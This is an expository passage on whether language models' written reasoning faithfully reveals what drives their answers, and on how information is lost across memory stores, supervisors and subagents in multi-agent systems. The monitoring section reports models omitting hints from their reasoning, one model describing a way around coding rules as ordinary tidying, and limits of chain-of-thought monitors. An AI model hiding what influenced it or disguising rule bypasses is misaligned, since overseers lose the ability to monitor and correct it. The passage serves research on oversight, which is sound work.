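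Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built groups of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, and this feature changed the models' answers even though none of the chains of thought mentioned it. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave newer models hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They also found that models often don't mention the hint, but they still considered written reasoning useful for monitoring. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more critical. It concludes from this literature that the mismatch between the written reasoning and what produced the answer is systematic, and most common with biased prompts, complex multi-step reasoning and predetermined answers.

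In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three models with three to eight billion parameters. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. This result is typical, but they dispute its usual interpretation, because a short text has to leave things out and an incomplete explanation can still be accurate in what it includes.

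Researchers took the chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the model had used its written reasoning, even though that reasoning left out some of the information it relied on.

They also sampled many chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one in *k* mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this chance was close to 0.9 for the model Gemma 3 4B but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in the form of metadata or marks beside the suggested option, it hardly rose with more attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. However, any model that sometimes mentions the hint will produce a rising curve. If it did so in 13% of attempts, the chance for 16 attempts would be

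1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

An engineer who reads one scratchpad would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

Their third experiment is a transplant of the scratchpad. It separates two routes by which a hint can raise the probability of C:

direct effect = P(C with the hint and the original reasoning) − P(C with no hint and the original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(C with no hint and the hinted reasoning) − P(C with no hint and the original reasoning)

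The original reasoning is what the model wrote before it saw the hint, and the hinted reasoning is what it wrote afterwards without mentioning the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, which means the hint changed the reasoning and the reasoning in turn changed the answer. The metadata hint states the answer outright and, as expected, affected the model's answer mostly directly rather than through the reasoning.

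An indirect effect does not make the hint itself available to later steps. The transplanted text may argue for C without mentioning the hint. A later step can then repeat that conclusion, which is relay, but it cannot work out that a professor suggested C or judge whether the professor is reliable.

These results also depend on a second model that judged whether each text mentioned the hint. It detected only 31% of the mentions that people found, so the true rate of omission may be lower than 80%. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion still held when they repeated the test with dots, using chains that contained none of the hint's words.

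### When the model cannot do without the text

A hint such as "the answer is C" requires no working out, so the model has little need to write about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests treating the chain of thought as a tool for tasks that need memory or planning. If a model cannot use some information without writing, the information should appear in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025.

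METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* tests this idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The researchers chose mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then gave it a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the questions were not multiple choice, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software change log that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

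They asked the model to solve each clue immediately, and counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. For the simple clues from Anthropic's earlier evaluations, the model gave the right solution a probability of at least 99%.

The results depend heavily on what counts as faithful. A strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, which the models did not reliably do even when the clue was complex. A relaxed standard requires only that the model show every major step of its reasoning. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This fails the strict standard because it misdescribes where the numbers came from, but it meets the relaxed one because it shows the calculation the model used. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required writing, the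 researchers found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

If the model cannot solve the clue without writing, its text must contain the working in some form, so that part of the outcome was guaranteed. The experiment also showed that the working was legible, which the design did not ensure.

METR also gave the reasoning and answers to OpenAI's o3 and had it judge, without seeing the clue, whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well on clues that the first model could use without writing out its reasoning, so a reader can detect that something is wrong even when the text doesn't mention the cause. These rates would still produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

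The models usually ignored the clues by default, so the researchers wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them. They acknowledge that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. As models improve, less information will have to pass through the text, so a task that requires writing for one model may not require it for the next.

### Text in place of internal storage

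If a model writes down an intermediate result, it should depend less on holding that result internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. The model's performance held up substantially better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. They conclude that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

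Suppose a model is asked how many pens remain after a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 15 pens. To answer directly, it must calculate 96 and keep that number available for the subtraction, all in one pass. If it writes "12 × 8 = 96" first, a later pass can read 96 as input and only needs to subtract 15. The text replaces both the internal storage of 96 and some of the depth the calculation needed.

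The difference may also be partly due to how the researchers carried out the ablation. At each position they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, but spared any for the ten most likely next tokens to avoid interfering with what the model was about to say. The direction for 96 therefore probably survives when the model is about to write "96". In a direct answer, 96 is an unspoken intermediate step and is not protected in this way, so the ablation may remove less of what matters when the model writes out its steps. A longer answer also offers more chances to recover from a mistake.

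Writing does not always replace the J-space. The same ablation badly damaged summaries, translations and sonnets, even though the model was producing text in all three tasks. Those tasks require choices that the earlier text doesn't record, such as what a passage is mainly about. Even in the pens example, the model has to select multiplication before it can write the calculation down.

A sharper test would combine ablation with an inserted error. The experimenter would change 96 to 86 in the written steps and see whether the answer moves from 81 to 71. If the text replaces internal storage, the model should follow the altered number more often with the J-space ablated than without, because it is less able to notice the mistake. An equal effect in both conditions would suggest that the model relies on the written number whether or not the J-space is intact.

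### Monitoring current models

For supervision, it may be enough that the text lets a reader detect what the model is doing, whether or not it is a complete explanation. This property is called monitorability, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements of it for a model released in September 2026 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluations come in three kinds:

- An intervention changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
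- In a process test, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome test has a measurable result, such as code that cheats on its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The monitor was itself a language model. OpenAI gave it the chain of thought alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything. OpenAI scored it on both the cases it caught and the cases it correctly cleared, so a monitor that flagged every run would not score well.

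Longer chains of reasoning were generally easier to monitor, and access to the reasoning helped a great deal. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. This pattern is consistent with Astra needing its scratchpad less often, which would mean that it uses more information without writing it down.

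In two tests, the gap persisted in long chains of thought. In one, a patient's opinion included with health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers still acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so the information was available for Astra to report even though the scratchpad didn't reveal its influence. In some coding tasks, Astra described a way around the rules as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint.

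The scores depend on the monitor as well as the model. When OpenAI's staff read individual cases, they found that some of the differences came from the monitor's errors, for instance about whether the user approved an action before or after it happened.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's monitorability has decreased and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Models can sometimes keep reasoning out of the text when a tester tells them to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires, which agrees with METR's argument. However, failing to find such concealment is weaker evidence than showing that it cannot happen.

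Outsiders can check little of this, because many scratchpad tests need the original text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, reports that as of May 2026 OpenAI showed users only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit the city even if the model wrote it, or state a reason more clearly than the model did. An engineer who builds on such a model can have it keep ordinary working notes, which she can cut, alter and reword. Her results will apply to those notes, but the model may have already reached its answer in the hidden reasoning before writing them.

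## Memory stores, subagents and supervisors

A scratchpad carries information from one step of a model to the next. Most agents also pass text between separate model calls through files, instructions and replies. A fact that reaches one call may never reach another, which makes an agent harder to design than a single model. But an agent is easier to test, because an engineer can read and change almost everything that passes between its parts.

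### The argument that language agents nearly have a workspace

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if global workspace theory is correct, engineers could easily build a language agent with phenomenal consciousness. Their argument is also relevant to availability, because they consider it uncontroversial that any system meeting their conditions would be access conscious. The conditions are close to the four that Butlin and colleagues derived from the theory. Modules work in parallel, and their representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, whose current contents affect which ones enter. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also require the workspace to maintain and manipulate its contents, partly to make them consistent with each other and over time. The workspace need only broadcast the results to sufficiently many modules.

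They reached these conditions by asking what consciousness is useful for and by imagining small changes to a conscious system. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of more, so a workspace does not need a fixed size. They also argue that a conscious person would not become unconscious by gaining one module that could send information to the workspace but receive nothing back, so broadcast does not need to reach every module.

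They then apply the conditions to the generative agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. These agents are characters in a simulated town called Smallville, and a version of GPT-3.5 decides what they do. Everything a character observes, believes or plans goes into a text file called the memory stream. Each entry has a timestamp and an importance score from the model. The file soon becomes too long to use whole, so before each decision a retrieval function ranks the entries:

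score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance to the current situation

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed, and only the highest-ranking entries affect the decision. From time to time, the model also generates general questions about its recent experience and adds its answers to the stream.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents fall short on modules and competition. One file handles perception, belief, desire and planning, so it is unclear whether there are separate modules, and everything enters the file, so nothing has to compete. They propose dividing the file into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. Each module rates its own contents. A competition function then periodically selects the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranking beliefs, desires and plans. The selected items can enter a central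 workspace, which forms plans, chooses actions and sends the results back. These changes are all made in the code around the model, so the model needs no new training.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss two objections. One is that a network of about five neurons could come close to meeting the conditions, and it is implausible that such a network is conscious. The other is that workspace theory explains which information is conscious within a person, and it doesn't follow that every system with a workspace is conscious. They have some sympathy with both objections, but reply that each assumes a further requirement that the critic should name. They believe language agents already meet the usual candidates, such as the capacity to represent, think or act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that anyone who finds conscious language agents implausible can instead treat the argument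 as a reason to doubt the theory.

Neither objection undermines claims about availability. A five-neuron network could make one signal available to a few consumers, which is unremarkable, and the question is about contents within a single system. The problem for these claims is that all the conditions describe how an agent is organised. An engineer could build the redesigned agent to specification and find that the model doesn't use most of the 50 items, just as some of He and Wu's networks didn't use their broadcast.

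### Whether a memory stream is a workspace

A memory stream by itself is only a store, like the travel agent's notes file. The prompt that receives the retrieved entries is more like a workspace, because the model can use its contents to reason, act and answer. But the prompt lasts for only one call and is usually used for one job.

The retrieval function can therefore make the same entry available for one job but not another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the travel agent uses Park's formula with all three weights set to 1 and retrieves entries that score at least 1.0. The note about Lyon is old, so its recency is 0.1, and its importance is 0.4.

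| Job | Relevance of the note | Score | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a departure airport | 0.9 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Answer "Where does the traveller live?" | 1.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Email the itinerary | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |

The note gets a low score for the email because nothing in "email the itinerary" suggests that a home address matters. To rate it as relevant, the model would have to work out that the traveller's home might determine the language, which is the inference the note was supposed to support. Raising the note's importance to 0.8 would bring its score for the email to 1.1, but the note would then also take up space in prompts for jobs that do not need it.

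### Whether repeated calls to one model are separate modules

In many agents, the supervisor and all the subagents are the same model with different prompts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument holds whether one model or several do the processing. A critic could reply that the modules in workspace theory are specialised, whereas every call to one model uses the same weights and general knowledge.

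Calls can still have different information about the job. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, popular coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor give each subagent its own context window and a restricted set of tools. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system in which subagents write machine-checkable proofs. Each subagent sees only the instructions, notes and files that the supervisor assigns to it, not the supervisor's conversation. In *SemaClaw* (2026), another agent framework, the supervisor receives a subagent's result without the reasoning that led to it.

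This isolation is enough to make the calls separate consumers. The email writer can use the fact that the traveller lives in Lyon only if its input text includes that fact, even if it shares weights with the flight subagent. But shared weights can make two calls agree without any communication between them. If the traveller's name is Camille, both calls might produce outputs suited to a French traveller, which would fit the note even if neither call had received it. Changing the city in the note reveals this, because outputs based only on the name would stay the same.

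### Agents built on workspace theory

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes a design called Global Workspace Agents. It has five roles, each played by a language model with its own prompt, and they work in rounds. An attention agent writes search queries, and the system retrieves matching items from long-term memory. A generator then writes several candidate thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5. A fourth agent picks the winning thought and decides whether to answer or think for another round. If it decides to answer, a response agent puts the winning thought into words. The shared state in each round is

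global state = short-term memory + current input + retrieved memories + a fixed description of the agent

The winning thought goes into short-term memory. When that memory exceeds a set length, the system moves lessons from it into long-term storage and overwrites the rest with a summary. The system also makes the generator's output more random when recent thoughts become too similar.

Shang reports no experiments, but the published prompts and program loop show where information can go. The generator, the critic and the agent that picks the winner all receive the global state, while the response agent receives only the current input and the winning thought. Suppose the attention agent retrieves the note about Lyon and the winning thought is "Recommend the morning flight". The response agent then has to write its reply without being given the city. The retrieved note is also missing from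 the next round, because short-term memory keeps the winning thought and the answered input but not the retrieved memories. A direct question about the traveller's home could start a new search, so the agent might still answer it correctly.

The loop is also further from workspace theory than the description suggests. Shang describes agents that respond whenever a broadcast concerns them, but the loop calls them in a fixed order. All the candidate thoughts come from one generator, so specialised modules do not compete.

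Other designs borrow less or aim at narrower tasks. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) mentions CogniPair, which simulates speed dating and hiring, and the Unified Mind Model, a general plan for autonomous agents. The paper's own system uses competition and broadcast only to monitor whether tools are working and to prioritize them.

### Where a content gets lost

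In an agent with a supervisor, a fact usually has to get through five stages before a subagent can use it. If there is only one route, the probability that the subagent uses the fact is the product of the probabilities at each stage, given success at the stages before it. If each stage works 90% of the time, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So an agent can lose a fact in about four runs out of ten even though no single part is especially unreliable.

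| Stage | How it can fail in the travel agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The traveller mentions Lyon in a chat, but the agent's notes leave it out | Search the whole store for the city |
| Retrieval | The note is in the file, but the search returns other notes | Put the note in the supervisor's prompt by hand |
| Use by the supervisor | The note is one of 200 lines in the prompt and has no effect | Remove the other lines |
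| Briefing | The supervisor's instructions to the email writer omit the city | Add the city to the instructions |
| Use by the subagent | The email writer receives the city but writes in English | Change the city in the instructions |

**Writing and retrieval.** *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) measured losses during writing and retrieval by comparing the model's normal answers with its answers on two easier versions of the task, one that supplied the exact stored items containing the answer and one that supplied the raw evidence.

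retrieval loss = accuracy with the right stored items − normal accuracy

writing loss = accuracy with the raw evidence − accuracy with the right stored items

reading loss = 1 − accuracy with the raw evidence

The results depended on how the agent stored its memories. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search selects from stored chunks of text, supplying the right chunks raised accuracy from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95. Retrieval caused 0.364 of the total loss of 0.450, or 81%. When memories were stored as notes, retrieval caused only 0.036, or 6%, which implies a total loss of about 0.6. The rest must have come from writing the notes or reading the evidence. Reading probably contributed less than writing, because the two together caused a loss of less than 0.09 with RAG. Improving the search would therefore help an agent that uses RAG a great deal, but would hardly help one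 that stores notes.

*MemAudit* (2026) made a similar comparison between everything in an agent's memory and what its normal search returned. It found that evidence was often in the store but the search failed to find it. A search can also return a vaguer version of the right fact. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), Amara writes a postcard to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the agent retrieved a memory that she does so "only during certain visits to places" and answered "Maybe". The correct answer was no, and the store contained enough information to give it.

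**Use after retrieval.** Agents often make errors even after retrieving the relevant memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that this accounted for 61% to 62% of all errors in each of three memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem. The source of errors varied by task. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors followed a successful retrieval, whereas 95.7% of LightMem's came from a failed retrieval.

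The benchmark tests for sycophancy, so the model may have made some of these later errors by following a memory it should have set aside, rather than by ignoring one. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) separates these possibilities by comparing the model's answers with and without the retrieved memories. If the memories make an answer worse, the model must have used them. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored them, or it may have known the answer already. Replacing the memory with a different one would show which explanation is right.

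A model can receive a fact in a long prompt and still fail to use it if it can't reason for long enough. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a table of yes-or-no decisions, one for each code. When the second agent sent a full table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, the model that read the message gave the right decision in only 22 of 25 cases. It was right in all 25 when the second agent sent only the relevant entry, and also when it received the full table but could reason for up to 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096.

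*AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. Subagents did best when the supervisor selected the relevant parts of its history for them. With no history, they lacked important details from earlier steps. With the full history, they often had to deal with irrelevant information, which is one reason not to copy everything into every prompt.

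**Briefing.** A supervisor may fail to pass on information that a subagent needs. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a supervisor had to build an AI agent and delegated the coding to a subagent that saw only what the supervisor wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the supervisor had the name of a required field but left it out of every message. The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes details that the supervisor sent only after the subagent had written the code. Most cases involved agents for compliance review, where the affected builds scored an average of 0.18 and the others 0.44. Some of that gap may be due to other mistakes made by supervisors that omit details.

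*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well 27 models write prompts for the members of a team. The models left out background that a role needed and sent information to the wrong role. In one scenario, they gave two instructions about handing over work to a role that should not have had them, one in 23.7% of cases and the other in 26.6%. Some models put the instruction to read a document inside the document itself, so the subagent could see the instruction only after it had already followed it.

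Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back to its supervisor. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a supervisor that told a subagent to look up a growth figure on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated access, and the supervisor could learn this only if the subagent reported it.

**Use by the receiver.** In another case from *Lost in Delegation*, a subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The supervisor believed it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." A swap that changed 2016 to 2015 in the subagent's message would probably have had little or no effect on the final answer. But the supervisor did have access to the date, since it compared the date with its own belief and gave a reason for rejecting it. When a swap has no effect, the receiver's reasoning, if there is any, may still show that the information got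 through.

### Facts that no agent thinks to mention

Agents that work as equals can also fail to share what they know. Psychologists study this failure in human groups using hidden-profile tasks, in which each member has some facts that the others lack, and the facts they all have point to the wrong decision. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only some members had.

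Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the design into HiddenBench, a test for language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to one town, where hotels have supplies. One agent also knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. The agents do not know that their information differs.

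Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. Single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it could usually solve with full information, so the second figure is partly a product of the design. To find out where the groups went wrong, they changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

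| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised what the others had said | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the favourite option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Full disclosure nearly eliminated the failures, so the models could combine the facts once they had them. They had failed because they didn't mention the facts to each other. A summary helped GPT-4.1 much less, because it can contain only what someone has already said. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything also had a limited effect. On three tasks, it raised their accuracy from 23.3% to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for single agents with all the facts.

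Larger groups did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although these results come from only seven tasks for groups of three and five for groups of seven. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more information. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reached 67.1%.

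A group of agents can reach a correct decision without having pooled its information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents on medical and disaster-response questions after planting false evidence. They scored each group's answers, and also scored its shared record by how many true facts it kept and how many false ones it left out. On average the groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but their records scored only 43.1%. On one set of medical questions, GPT-5 answered 86.2% correctly with a record that scored 33.2%. Many questions did not depend on the facts that were missing or wrong. Mert Cemri and colleagues had earlier catalogued how multi-agent systems fail. Wan and colleagues summarise those findings as recurring failures of coordination and verification, and a correct answer can hide either kind.

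### Whether a supervisor that can ask anything has access to everything

Suppose the travel agent's supervisor can search every file and question every subagent. The facts they hold are then retrievable, but not yet available to the supervisor, because several things can go wrong before it can use them.

The supervisor has to know that there is something to ask. Chu and Shen found that asking first is very effective when an agent knows exactly what it lacks, as the agent with the error code did. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agent with the table supported a correct decision in all 100 cases if it was first told the code, and in 74 if it had to send entries without knowing it. The agents in HiddenBench, however, had no reason to suspect that anyone else knew about the dam. A supervisor ordering a meal is in the same position if it has never heard of the traveller's nut allergy.

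It also has to ask properly. Another model, Gemma, failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 cases right by asking first and 37 without asking, so being able to ask did not help.

The reply then has to contain the information the supervisor needs. Chu and Shen give the example of two agents that check whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If the supervisor asks each agent how likely it is that the types match, both correctly answer 50%, and the supervisor learns nothing. If it asks each agent which type it knows about, it can compare the answers. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct decisions out of 60, while forwarding the underlying facts gave 60. A supervisor that collects only conclusions can therefore lack information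 that its subagents would have given it if asked.

Finally, the subagent call that made a decision may have ended before the supervisor asks about it. In *AppSci-Bench*, every call to the subagent starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls remain. If the travel agent works the same way and the supervisor asks the flight subagent why it rejected an earlier flight, a new call will answer. It can read only what the earlier call saved, but it may give a plausible reason even if the actual one wasn't saved.

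An engineer can measure how much this matters by giving a fact only to a subagent and setting the supervisor a job that depends on it, without mentioning it. Suppose the supervisor asks for the fact in 40% of runs, the reply contains it in 90% of those, and the supervisor then uses it in 95%. These rates are invented. The supervisor uses the fact in

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.34

or about a third of runs. If the engineer tells the supervisor to find out the fact and use it, the first factor becomes 1 and the result rises to about 0.86. The second figure describes what the supervisor can do on request. The first is a better measure of what is available to it.

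### Testing the finished travel agent

In a simpler version of the travel agent, the supervisor reads the notes at the start of each job and writes instructions for the flight subagent, the budget tool and the email writer. The flight subagent can still search the notes itself. An engineer wants to know whether the traveller's home city is globally available, so she changes "Lyon" to "Osaka" in the notes and nothing else. She tests each consumer 40 times with each city. All the results in this example are invented.

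| Consumer | Output that fits Osaka | Notes name Osaka | Notes name Lyon | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight subagent | Departure from an airport near Osaka | 38 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.95 |
| Budget tool | Totals in yen | 36 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Email writer | Email in Japanese | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.30 |
| Supervisor | "Osaka", when asked | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four consumers pass, so the breadth is 0.75. Forty runs are enough to show that the email writer is different. Its true rate probably lies between 0.18 and 0.45, and the budget tool's between 0.77 and 0.96. The runs are too few to show a difference between the budget tool and the flight subagent.

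The supervisor's perfect score is the least informative, because the question specifies which note to look for. The budget tool's score also needs careful interpretation, because the tool receives only a currency code from the supervisor, not the city. Its 36 successes show that the supervisor can work out a currency from a city and pass it on.

The email writer's low score could mean that it never received the city or that it received the city but didn't use it. To find out, the engineer sends it the note directly, worded as in the file and with no mention of language. It now writes in Japanese in 38 of 40 runs, so it could already use the city, and the delivery had failed. The saved instructions confirm this, since the supervisor mentioned the city to the email writer in only 13 of the original 40 runs, and 12 of those 13 emails were in Japanese. Rewriting the email writer's prompt would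 have helped very little, so the engineer should change the supervisor's instructions or have the code send the note to the email writer every time.

The flight subagent passed, but the supervisor might have chosen the airport for it. The engineer tests this with a transplant, designed like those of He and Wu so that each explanation predicts a different result. She gives the flight subagent a private table that lists a departure airport for each home city, and she prepares two runs:

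- In the recipient run, the notes say Lyon. The table maps Lyon to Geneva and Osaka to Kobe.
- In the donor run, the notes say Osaka. The table maps Osaka to Kansai.

She then replaces the supervisor's message to the flight subagent in the recipient run with the one from the donor run.

| Departure airport | What the flight subagent did with the message | Runs out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | Ignored it and used the note about Lyon | 2 |
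| Kansai | Relayed an airport that the message already named | 4 |
| Kobe | Recombined "Osaka" from the message with its own table | 34 |

As a check, she reinserts the recipient run's own message, and the subagent books from Geneva in 39 of 40 runs. The change to Kobe therefore came from the content of the donor's message. In most runs, the flight subagent received the city and used it in its own task.

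The four Kansai bookings are ambiguous because Kansai is Osaka's main international airport, so the subagent could have chosen it from general knowledge without consulting its table. The engineer can read the message to check. If it contains only the fact that the traveller lives in Osaka, the subagent cannot have relayed the airport. She could also repeat the test with a donor table that maps Osaka to a less obvious airport, such as Nagoya.

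Every test so far has used a job that the designer planned for. Once the engineer has fixed the email writer's instructions, she asks the agent for a packing list, something it has never had to write. A traveller from Lyon needs a plug adapter in New York, but one from Osaka usually doesn't, because ordinary two-pin Japanese plugs fit American sockets. The request mentions neither plugs nor the traveller's home. The list leaves out the adapter in 33 of 40 runs when the home city in the notes is Osaka and in 5 of 40 when it is Lyon, an effect of 0.70. The agent can use the city for a purpose that nobody built a route for, although less reliably than for choosing an airport.
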